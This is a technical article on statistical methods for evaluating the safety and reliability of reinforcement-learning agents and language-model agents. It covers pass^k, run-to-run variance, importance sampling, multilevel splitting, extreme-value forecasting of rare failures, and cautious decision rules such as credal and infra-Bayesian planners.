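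Checking results as they arrive also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an evaluator compares two identical policies after each of ten equal batches of episodes and stops as soon as the difference is significant at 5%. She has about a 19% chance of declaring a difference. With five checks the chance is about 14%, but she can bring it back to 5% by planning the five checks in advance and requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each.

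Stopping a test early is sometimes justified, especially if the test itself can hurt people. A rule set in advance can allow this, for example by stopping the test quickly if a policy looks dangerous but requiring the full number of episodes before approving it. The difference estimated at an early stop is usually too large, because tests tend to stop when chance has made the gap look large.

### A few training runs on many tasks

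Training takes a lot of computation, so reinforcement learning researchers often compare algorithms using only three to ten runs on each of many tasks. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed how unreliable these comparisons can be. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs to simulate typical studies. The usual summary, the median across games of an algorithm's average scores, varied enough between draws to change which algorithm looked better. They estimated that reliable medians needed 50 to 100 runs per game.

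They recommended three tools for studies that can't do so many runs. The first is a *stratified bootstrap*, which resamples runs separately within each game, so that every resample contains every game. In their tests, its intervals were accurate with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The method treats the games as fixed, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about how the algorithm would do on other games.

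The second is a *performance profile*, a graph of the share of runs scoring above each possible score, averaged over the games. The low end of the curve shows how many runs failed, and if two curves cross, the better algorithm depends on the required score.

The third is the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It gives narrower intervals than the median and isn't distorted by a few extreme scores. But this stability comes from ignoring the tails. In the earlier example where 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0, the interquartile mean is 720, because 25 of the 30 failures are discarded. With 25 failures it would be 800, the same as for an algorithm that never failed.

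Each run's score was already an average over 100 test episodes, so a policy that failed disastrously in one of them could score almost the same as one that never did. Even the performance profile doesn't show such failures unless it is drawn from the returns of individual episodes.

Another of their measures, the *optimality gap*, does keep the low scores. It is the average shortfall below a target score, with scores above the target counted as zero shortfall. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR contains the same kind of average, but here the evaluator chooses the threshold. The optimality gap would therefore be better than the interquartile mean for detecting algorithms that sometimes fail.

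Agarwal and colleagues also argue that having everyone use the same seeds wouldn't solve the problem. Fixed seeds make a result easier to reproduce, but they don't show whether it would hold with other seeds, and they may happen to favour one algorithm.

### Choosing where to spend the next episode

An evaluator with several candidates can test the more promising ones more heavily. With five policies and 1,000 episodes, she could run 100 of each, drop the three that look worst, and divide the remaining 500 between the other two. Those two would then have 350 episodes each, instead of 200 under an equal split. But she may keep a policy only because its rare disasters haven't appeared yet, or drop one because a disaster appeared early.

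Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, study how to allocate a fixed number of samples to find the option with the least extreme tail risk. They judge a method by its probability of choosing the wrong option. Estimating each option's CVaR directly works badly at very extreme levels, because most samples give no information about losses that large.

Ahn and Kim's method instead estimates how fast the probability of a loss falls as the loss gets larger. They assume that, far enough into the tail, multiplying the loss by x multiplies the probability of exceeding it by x^(−1/β). A higher β, called the *tail index*, means a heavier tail. For instance, doubling the loss makes it a quarter as likely to be exceeded when β = 1/2, and an eighth as likely when β = 1/3. They prove that an option with a lower index than all the others also has the lowest tail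 probability, value at risk and CVaR at sufficiently extreme levels.

The method can therefore use moderately large losses, which are more common than extreme ones. It divides samples among the options so that the probability of a wrong choice falls as fast as possible. Ahn and Kim show that it outperforms the standard methods when the losses of interest are rare enough relative to the number of samples, but the standard methods can be better for less extreme losses.

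A policy with a lower tail index is guaranteed to be safer only when losses are sufficiently extreme. Suppose policy A's loss exceeds t with probability 1,000/t³ and policy B's with probability 10/t², for any t above 10. A has the lower tail index, but it is more likely than B to lose more than any given amount between 10 and 100. A is safer only for losses above 100, which occur just 0.1% of the time under either policy.

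The assumption also rules out losses with a fixed maximum. A car on the grid can't return less than −12, and a robot in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks can break only a limited number of rules in 1,000 steps, so the method suits financial losses or waiting times better than these tests. Where it applies, Ahn and Kim suggest first finding the options with acceptable average losses, because an option can avoid disasters by performing badly all the time.

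### Tasks and attempts in tests of language models

Tests of language-model agents have the same two levels as tests of learning algorithms, with tasks in place of runs and repeated attempts at each task in place of episodes.

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench introduced *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at a task, to measure consistency. The older *pass@k* is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that successfully rebooks a flight 70% of the time. In three attempts, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 34.3% chance of succeeding every time. *Pass@k* suits a programmer who can pick the best of several drafts, while an airline whose customers each get one attempt is better served by *pass^k*.

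To score a benchmark, we calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. The two agents described earlier both succeed 90% of the time. The agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks has a pass^8 of 90%, while the agent that fails one time in ten on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43%.

The chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts, called pass^k, is hard to estimate from a few attempts. If an agent succeeds c times in n attempts, the standard estimate is the share of all possible sets of k of those attempts that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 attempts and k = 8, only one of the 45 possible sets qualifies, which gives 2.2%. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and treats 2.2% as the agent's real chance of eight successes in a row. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% has a 16.8% chance.

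*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* uses a simpler estimate, (c/n)^k, which gives 16.8% in this case but has its own problem. The table shows both estimates of pass^8 for an agent whose true success rate is 80%.

| Successes in 10 attempts | Probability | Standard estimate | Simpler estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20.0% | 43.0% |
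| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over many tests | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The standard estimate is right on average but almost never close in a single test, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The simpler estimate is too high on average because, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, raising a rate to a high power exaggerates lucky results more than unlucky ones. Averaging the standard estimate over 100 similar tasks would reduce its standard deviation to 3 points, but averaging can't remove the simpler estimate's bias. For a single task, the evaluator needs many more than k attempts.

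pass^k also has a limit in common with other threshold measures, because it counts every failure equally. An agent that politely gives up and one that deletes a customer's account can have the same score.

### How much agents' scores vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on *SWE-Bench-Verified*, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested three models with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. They ran each of the six combinations on the whole benchmark ten times at each of two *temperature* settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its next word, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

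The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. For example, the model Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer could easily report a gain of 2 or 3 points just by running the same agent twice.

Results still varied at temperature zero, a setting that should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly. Small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can change one word, and everything after it may then change too. In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were identical. The agent then searched a single file in one attempt and a whole directory in the other, and only the second attempt solved the problem. Using the same seed or settings therefore doesn't remove the need to repeat the test.

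Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures apply to the same 500 problems and don't include uncertainty about how the agents would do on others.

They also calculated pass@5, an optimistic measure, and pass^5, a pessimistic one. Their summary describes 24.9 points as the largest gap between the two, but according to their detailed results, it is the largest gain from pass@1, the average success rate, to pass@5. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 can be wider. On R2E-Gym, the model DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so the gap was 37.4 points.

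These numbers also imply that DeepSWE-preview solves some problems almost every time and others almost never. If it had the same 34.4% chance of solving each problem, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 would be 0.5%.

### More attempts or more tasks?

Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance formula for training runs also holds for an agent's average score, so repeating the same tasks can't reduce the variance that comes from differences between tasks. In their simulated data for 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each, the average score was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, which is 2.9 times too small.

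In their simulation, success rates were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Under that assumption, one attempt at each of 400 tasks would give an expected standard error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. For estimating average performance in general, it is better to add tasks than to repeat them, but an evaluator who wants to know which tasks are unreliable has to repeat them.

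The right standard error also depends on which tasks the comparison is meant to cover. If only the 20 tested tasks matter, such as the 20 procedures an agent will carry out at a hospital, the standard error doesn't include the variance between tasks. It is then 2.0 points in the simulation, and more attempts can bring it as close to zero as needed. If the tasks are a sample of future work, the variance between them remains however often the agent repeats them. The formula assumes that the sample is random, so it can't correct for a benchmark whose tasks are easier than the real ones.

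Pairing by task helps for the same reason as pairing by starting position. Milletarì and Kundu compared a language model before and after further training with reinforcement learning, on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. On the retail tasks, its success rate rose from 64.0% to 67.9%, with standard errors of 4.1 and 4.2 points. If the two scores came from different tasks, the 3.9-point gain would have a standard error of 5.9 points and could easily be chance. They compared the model's results on the same tasks and estimated the standard error of the gain at 0.8 points.

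A model can get worse at some tasks even when its average improves. On the banking tasks, the success rate rose by 14.5 points, but the model improved on 69 tasks and got worse on 28. Across all five settings, Milletarì and Kundu found that 164 of 507 tasks changed significantly at the 5% level. If training had changed nothing, about 25 would have done so by chance, so most of the 164 changes are probably real. In retail, however, only 10 of 98 changes were significant, and chance alone would produce about five. An operator worried about one retail task should repeat it before concluding that training made it safer or more dangerous.

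## What can be done when failures are too rare to sample?

None of these comparisons works if neither procedure fails during the test. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100 million ordinary episodes. The alternative is to test the agent mostly in situations where it is likely to fail.

An evaluator might do this to find a failure, so that developers can fix it, or to estimate how often failures occur. Estimating is harder because she has to find every common kind of failure and know how often each would arise in ordinary use.

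### Finding failures

Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for mazes in which agents with human-level average performance would fail (*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*). They found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. The failures carried over to other agents, including some with very different designs. But the search doesn't show how often an ordinary maze would cause such a failure.

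The share of tests that end in failure depends on the search method as well as the agent. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared random testing with five kinds of *fuzz testing*, which automatically generates large numbers of test situations to provoke crashes. Each method had 12 hours to find crashes by the same trained agent on each of three simulated tasks. In the hill and traffic tasks, failing to arrive in time also counts as a crash. The table shows the average share of tests that ended in a distinct crash.

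| Search method | Driving up a hill | Walking on two legs | City traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | 0.9% | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| MDPFuzz | 1.3% | 3.3% | 15.2% |
| CureFuzz | 1.2% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| G-Model | 0.5% | 1.0% | 7.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| QDFuzz | 1.2% | 5.6% | 9.0% |

Each column describes a single agent, but the crash share in the city traffic column ranges from 3.8% to 15.2%. Only random testing comes close to measuring an ordinary failure rate. In separate tests on 1,000 random situations, the three agents failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of the time.

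MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, but its crashes in city traffic fell into only two groups of similar trajectories, compared with about six for random testing and ten for G-Model. Different methods also rarely found crashes from the same starting situations, so Kang and colleagues suggest combining them.

One method counts a crash only if a second, well-trained agent gets through the same situation. This excludes impossible tests, which makes sense when the goal is to find faults in an agent. But an estimate of risk to passengers should include unavoidable crashes if the situations that cause them can occur.

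### Importance sampling

An evaluator can test difficult situations more often than they normally occur, then correct for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose 1% of starting situations are difficult, and an agent fails in 10% of episodes that start in one and never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 10% of 1%, or 0.1%.

Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of ordinary episodes, and only in difficult situations, which arise in 1% of episodes. In 1,000 ordinary episodes, an evaluator would expect one failure and have a 37% chance of seeing none. The standard error, relative to the true rate, is √(0.999/(1,000 × 0.001)), or about 100%. If she instead starts all 1,000 episodes in difficult situations, she can expect 100 failures. Multiplying the observed failure rate by 0.01, the share of ordinary episodes with difficult situations, gives an estimate of the overall rate with a relative standard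 error of √(0.9/(1,000 × 0.1)), or 9.5%. Ordinary testing would need about 111,000 episodes to be as precise.

*Importance sampling* generalises this correction. Let p(x) be the probability of starting situation x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure that starts from x gets the weight p(x)/q(x), and the estimated failure rate is

(sum of the weights of all failures) / (number of episodes)

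The estimate is right on average because the weight exactly cancels the change in how often x appears. This requires q(x) to be above zero wherever the agent can fail. The evaluator in the example could ignore the easy starts only because we assumed that they never lead to failure.

Uesato and colleagues work out which q minimizes the variance of the estimate. If f(x) is the chance of failure from x, the variance depends on the sum of p(x)² × f(x)/q(x) over all starts, which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x). A start that is 100 times as likely to lead to failure should therefore get ten times as many tests, relative to how often it normally occurs. Running the agent repeatedly from the single most dangerous start would find a failure fastest, but it would give no information about the other starts.

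### A predictor trained on weaker agents

The evaluator doesn't know f(x), so Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict it. Because their final agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, they used records from earlier in training, when the agents had failed more often. The network's inputs were the starting situation, how far the agent's training had progressed, and how much random noise the training program had added to the agent's actions.

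They tested the method on a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall counted as a failure, and on the humanoid that has to stand without falling. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random starts for the car or 10,000 for the humanoid and ran the agent only from the start with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this with new draws until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they sampled starts by the square-root rule, using predicted risks in place of true ones, and weighted the failures to correct for the uneven sampling.

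| Episodes needed | Racing car | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Failure rate to within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate to within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two are for 95% confidence. In the median case, finding a failure with the predictor took 198 times fewer episodes for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Finding a humanoid failure took an average of 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

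The savings for estimating the failure rate were much smaller, about 15-fold for the car and 34-fold for the humanoid. Estimating the rate requires sampling from all the situations that contribute much to the risk, whereas a search can stop at the first failure.

Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starts that had led to failures during training. On the humanoid, this usually found a failure in fewer episodes than random testing did, with a median of 10,000. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those starts, although it could still fail from others.

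The predictor relies on the final agent failing in situations similar to those where its weaker versions failed. It doesn't have to get the level of risk right, because overestimating every start's risk by the same factor doesn't change which tests are chosen. But it may miss a new kind of failure that appears late in training, because it has no examples of it.

### How a precise estimate can be badly wrong

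Suppose the agent in the earlier example also fails in one in 1,000 episodes from easy starts, for a reason the predictor doesn't recognise. Its true failure rate is now about 0.2%. An evaluator runs 500 episodes from difficult starts and 500 from easy ones, so each failure has a weight of 0.02 if it came from a difficult start and 1.98 if it came from an easy one.

There is a 61% chance that none of the easy starts leads to a failure. In that case, her estimate is about 0.1%, half the true rate, and its apparent standard error is only 13% of the estimate. If one easy start does lead to a failure, the estimate rises to about 0.3%. The estimates are right on average, but most tests make the agent look safer than it is.

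Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that the error can be far larger and still leave no sign in the data. In their example, a system fails if a normally distributed disturbance is too large in either direction. We can think of the disturbance as a side wind and the system as a car, which fails if wind from the left is more than four standard deviations from average or wind from the right is more than three. The true failure rate is 0.138%.

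If the evaluator knows only about failures caused by wind from the left, she might centre her test winds at four standard deviations on that side. About half of her tests then end in failure, and after 1,000 tests her weighted estimate of the failure probability is about 0.003%, with a standard error of 7% of that figure. Despite its small standard error, the estimate is 44 times too low because it leaves out failures caused by wind from the right. Her tests are very unlikely to reveal the error, since each has only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of including a strong enough wind from that side.

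Methods that adjust q as results come in can have the same problem. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate failure regions. One such method never found the third region, and its estimates were biased.

Uesato and colleagues reduce this risk for the humanoid with a predictor that gives higher failure probabilities to starts unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random tests alongside the targeted ones and using the random estimate if it includes several failures. Running both needs at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone. If the random tests produce no failures, they still give the zero-event upper limit described earlier, which doesn't depend on the predictor.

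Importance sampling can also estimate how often a language model produces a rare output when it answers the same query many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from altered versions of the model, which misbehave more often, and then reweights the results. It reports estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Long outputs make this difficult because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is 1.01, the weight of a 1,000-token answer is about 21,000. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested their method on events whose probabilities they could check independently. For events rarer than one in 10 million in a small model, 95% of estimates were within about a factor of 16 of the true probability, on average across events. That is accurate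 enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not to show that one model is twice as safe as another.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

*Multilevel splitting* estimates a rare event as a chain of more common ones. It needs a score that shows how close each episode came to failure, such as the smallest gap between a car and any other vehicle. Suppose the gap falls below 10 metres in 10% of simulated trips, below 5 metres in 10% of those, below 2 metres in 10% of those, and to zero in 10% of those. The crash rate is then

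0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

To measure this, an evaluator can:

1. run 1,000 trips with random traffic and weather, and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps
2. copy those trips until there are 1,000 again, and make small random changes to each copy's traffic and weather
3. keep a changed copy only if its gap is still below the level that the first 100 trips reached, and otherwise go back to the version before the change
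4. repeat with smaller and smaller gaps until enough trips end in a crash, then multiply the shares together

The random changes have to follow a rule that keeps ordinary conditions more common than strange ones. Otherwise the later trips would no longer represent normal traffic.

With 1,000 trips at each of the four levels, each share has a relative error of 9.5%. If these errors are independent, the final estimate has a relative error of about 19%. Ordinary testing would need about 278,000 trips for the same precision, and 4,000 ordinary trips would have a 67% chance of including no crash. In practice, splitting is less precise than this because the copies resemble each other. If the crash were ten times rarer, splitting would need only one more level, while ordinary testing would need ten times as many trips.

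In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) combined splitting with a form of importance sampling to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles of simulated highway driving, using about a hundredth as many simulations as standard methods.

Splitting doesn't work when the only possible results are pass and fail, because nothing distinguishes a near miss from a safe episode. Uesato and colleagues give this as their reason for not using it. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal score would be the chance that an unfinished episode will end in failure. But at the start, that chance is the failure rate the evaluator is trying to estimate.

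Splitting can also miss a kind of failure. Suppose a sensor fault causes a second kind of crash, also once in 10,000 trips, but in conditions where the car would otherwise keep a wide gap. The first 1,000 trips have a 90% chance of including no such crash. If they include none, the evaluator keeps only trips with ordinary near misses, and small changes to those are unlikely to produce the fault. Her estimate stays at about one in 10,000, half the true rate.

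### Extrapolating beyond the worst result

*Extreme value theory* uses moderately bad results to estimate how often much worse ones will occur. For many distributions, the amounts by which results exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*. Among results above u, the share that exceeds it by more than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and ξ is the same as Ahn and Kim's tail index. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, no result can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

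Suppose 50 of 1,000 episodes have a cost above 50, with an average excess of 20, and the evaluator wants to know how often the cost will be above 150. The average excess is σ/(1 − ξ), so each value of ξ determines σ.

| ξ | σ | Estimated share of episodes with a cost above 150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 24 | 1 in 156,000 |
| 0 | 20 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 1 in 1,150 |

With 50 results above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, so the test can't reliably distinguish these three values, even though the highest estimate is 135 times the lowest. A lower threshold would provide more data, but the formula might fit it less well.

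Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested a related method against actual results. They measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model responds to that query with a particular unwanted behaviour. This gives a graded score even when every answer in an ordinary test is acceptable. They fitted a curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

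For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. In the model, the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. Here it halves, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the top 0.01% and 10⁻¹ for the top 0.001%. A deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include a query that elicits the behaviour about one time in ten.

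In tests with queries that asked for harmful instructions, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off.

A simpler method, which fitted a standard distribution to all the queries instead of the ten highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. The most dangerous queries were therefore a better guide to the tail than typical ones. However, a fit to only ten values depends heavily on which queries the evaluation includes, and the study didn't test forecasts for the billions of queries that a popular model receives.

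### Hazards that the test leaves out

All these methods estimate the tail of the test distribution, which may differ from the distribution the agent meets in use. If the evaluator knows how the two differ, she can sometimes correct for it by changing the weights. For example, if difficult starts make up 3% of real trips instead of 1%, her 1,000 episodes from difficult starts imply an overall failure rate of 0.3% instead of 0.1%.

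But no weight can add a situation that the test omits. Suppose a car fails on one in 100,000 trips in a simulator without ice. If 2% of real trips are icy and the car fails on 5% of those, its true failure rate is about one in 1,000. More simulated trips would only make the wrong figure more precise. A cautious rule that considers a set of plausible models helps only if at least one of them includes ice.

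A simulator can also overstate how often a system fails. When Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, its users had driven more than 10 million miles. The estimated rate of one failure per 1,250 miles would imply about 8,000 failures over that distance, yet Norden and colleagues note a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Drivers may have prevented many failures by taking over, since OpenPilot requires supervision, or the simulated traffic may have been harder than real traffic. The estimate alone can't distinguish these explanations.

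Tests of language models often have to trade realism against measuring rare events. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but their prompts were strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and generating the prompts differently changed the estimated probabilities substantially. They therefore present the results as comparisons between models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

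In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue that most safety tests cover too little, don't represent real use, and are recognisable as tests. For a more realistic test, they take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next response. In their study of GPT-5.4, this method correctly predicted the direction of change for 92% of the kinds of behaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release.

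But replaying conversations is still ordinary sampling. As Eshra and colleagues point out, it loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a new model once they discover what it can do.

Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their queries to it, and that others may use it in new settings. They suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, to forecast how much longer a deployment can run at low risk. Those forecasts would use real queries, but only once people were already using the model.

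## How do cautious decision rules fare under these measures?

The two-route grid comes from an experiment on planning with little data about a hazard. Löhr and colleagues did not let their agents explore. Each agent received a fixed set of records, with 1,000 safe visits to every ordinary cell and k visits to each hazard cell, where k ranged from 1 to 50. Every recorded visit to a hazard cell had the true 10% chance of a crash. The agent planned a route from these records and then drove it 1,000 times. Löhr and colleagues repeated this for 150 random datasets with three planners:

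- The *point-estimate planner* takes the share of recorded visits that ended in a crash as the true risk, and maximises mean return.
- The *CVaR planner* uses the same estimates but maximises the 10% CVaR of return.
- The *credal planner* also maximises the 10% CVaR, but assumes the least favourable crash risks that its records leave plausible.

The point-estimate planner averaged a return of 19.1 and crashed on 27% of drives. Its return was slightly below the direct route's 20.4 because, when it had few records, it sometimes went around a cell with a recorded crash and crossed a fourth hazard cell instead.

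The credal planner never crashed, whatever the value of k. It always took the detour, so its mean return was 14, about a quarter lower, and its worst tenth of drives also averaged 14.

The CVaR planner's results depended on chance, because it drives into the hazard whenever the records for a road contain no crash. For a given road through three hazard cells, the chance that the records contain no crash is 0.9^(3k), which is 73% for k = 1, 39% for k = 3 and 8% for k = 8.

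The credal planner avoids this because a clean record doesn't rule out much. After eight safe visits, its credal set still includes crash risks up to 21%. At that risk, eight safe visits in a row would happen about 15% of the time, which is the cut-off for inclusion. The upper limit is 85% after one safe visit and 9% after twenty. If one of eight visits ended in a crash, the set would range from about 0.8% to 44%.

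The same pattern appeared on a much larger map, where the direct route crossed a belt of hazard cells and led to a crash 13.5% of the time. Over 30 datasets, the CVaR planner took this route until it had 67 records per hazard cell, and became safe only at 167. The credal planner was safe throughout. Its detour returned 164, only about 3% less than the direct route's mean of 169.4.

On the small grid, the credal planner also needed those 1,000 records of each ordinary cell to choose the detour. Its rule treats a small crash risk as plausible even in a cell with no recorded crashes, and the detour has 25 such cells before the goal. With 1,000 records each, the worst plausible crash probability for the whole detour is 4.6%. With 100 records each, it would be 38%, and the worst tenth of drives could average about −30, because a crash near the end of the detour comes after many steps. A crash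 on the short route can return no less than −14, so the credal planner would take that route despite its hazards (calculated from the rules of the experiment).

### Learning while assuming the worst

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of decision-making for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to some questions but not others, and picks the action with the highest expected reward under the least favourable answers to the questions without probabilities. This resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, but differs mainly in how the agent learns. When an observation rules out a possible future, the agent keeps a record of that future's value so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

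Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this kind. In one test, it chose repeatedly between two options. The first gave 1 point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second gave 1 point with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step, perhaps to the agent's disadvantage, so past results did not help predict future ones.

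The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second option, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its regret can't exceed 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always chooses the first option. But each rival Bayesian agent started out certain of a single pair of probabilities. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent that considered all the allowed pairs equally likely would also choose the second option and do equally well.

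The other test is more informative because the agent can learn. One option gives 1 point 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, the option that gives points more often also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to whether the world is risky. The table shows results when 99% of worlds were risky.

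| Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Bayesian, expecting 99% risky worlds | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Bayesian, expecting 1% risky worlds | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |

The catastrophe rates in the study are all multiples of 0.5%, which would fit 200 runs per setting. The regret figures imply that each run had 100 choices and that choosing the trap lost the agent 1,000 points 1% of the time.

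We can use this to calculate how wrong a Bayesian agent's prior has to be before the agent fails. If the probability of a risky world is a, the better-paying option is worth 0.7 − 10a per choice and the other is worth 0.3. The two are equal at a = 4%, so a Bayesian agent that assigned a higher probability would also have been cautious once it knew which option paid better. Infra-Bayesian caution protects against a badly wrong prior, and Aryal and colleagues chose a prior wrong enough to make the Bayesian agent fail.

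### A pessimist with a mentor

The pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) ignores the least likely possibilities. It ranks its models of the world by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a chosen level. It then maximises the lowest expected return among the models it has kept. If the level is 95% and four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, the agent keeps the first three. A disaster predicted only by the 8% model can then make the agent reject a plan, but one predicted only by the 2% model has no influence.

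An agent like this avoids anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already believed to be safe. At each step the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to their probabilities. If the mentor's expected return in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action.

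They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. Under their safety theorem, for any event in a broad class, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, it never causes the event unless it has happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event beforehand, whereas an evaluator counting hazards does.

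The theorem doesn't limit how often an event happens after the first time. If the mentor has crashed the car once, a crash is no longer unprecedented. An evaluator comparing this agent with others would also need to count the mentor's accidents, since the agent learns from the mentor's risky actions without taking them itself.

The theorems assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and the exact agent generally needs too much computation to build. Cohen and Hutter present proofs instead of experiments, so they report no mean return or CVaR to compare with the other results.

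### An adjustable attitude to the unknown

Instead of always assuming the worst, an agent can give some weight to the best. The *Hurwicz rule* scores an option as

(1 − w) × lowest plausible mean + w × highest plausible mean

where w runs from 0 for a pessimist to 1 for an optimist. On the grid after eight safe visits, the short route's mean could be anywhere from 10.3 to 32. If the agent knows that the detour returns 14, it switches to the short route once w exceeds about 0.17, so a little optimism is enough to change the decision.

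In *Feeling Optimistic?*, Beard, Butts and Gu (2023) built this rule into a planner that simulates possible futures before each move. They tested it in 500 trials of a sailing task on a 40-by-40 grid with reefs around the edge. The boat had a broken rudder, and the wind in each cell could change direction at every step.

With w = 0 (full pessimism), the planner almost completely avoided the reefs, but so did a standard planner that ignores uncertainty about its model. Full pessimism therefore reduced reward without making the boat noticeably safer. With moderate values of w, the planner earned up to about 10% more reward than the standard planner, while full optimism led it to take needless gambles.

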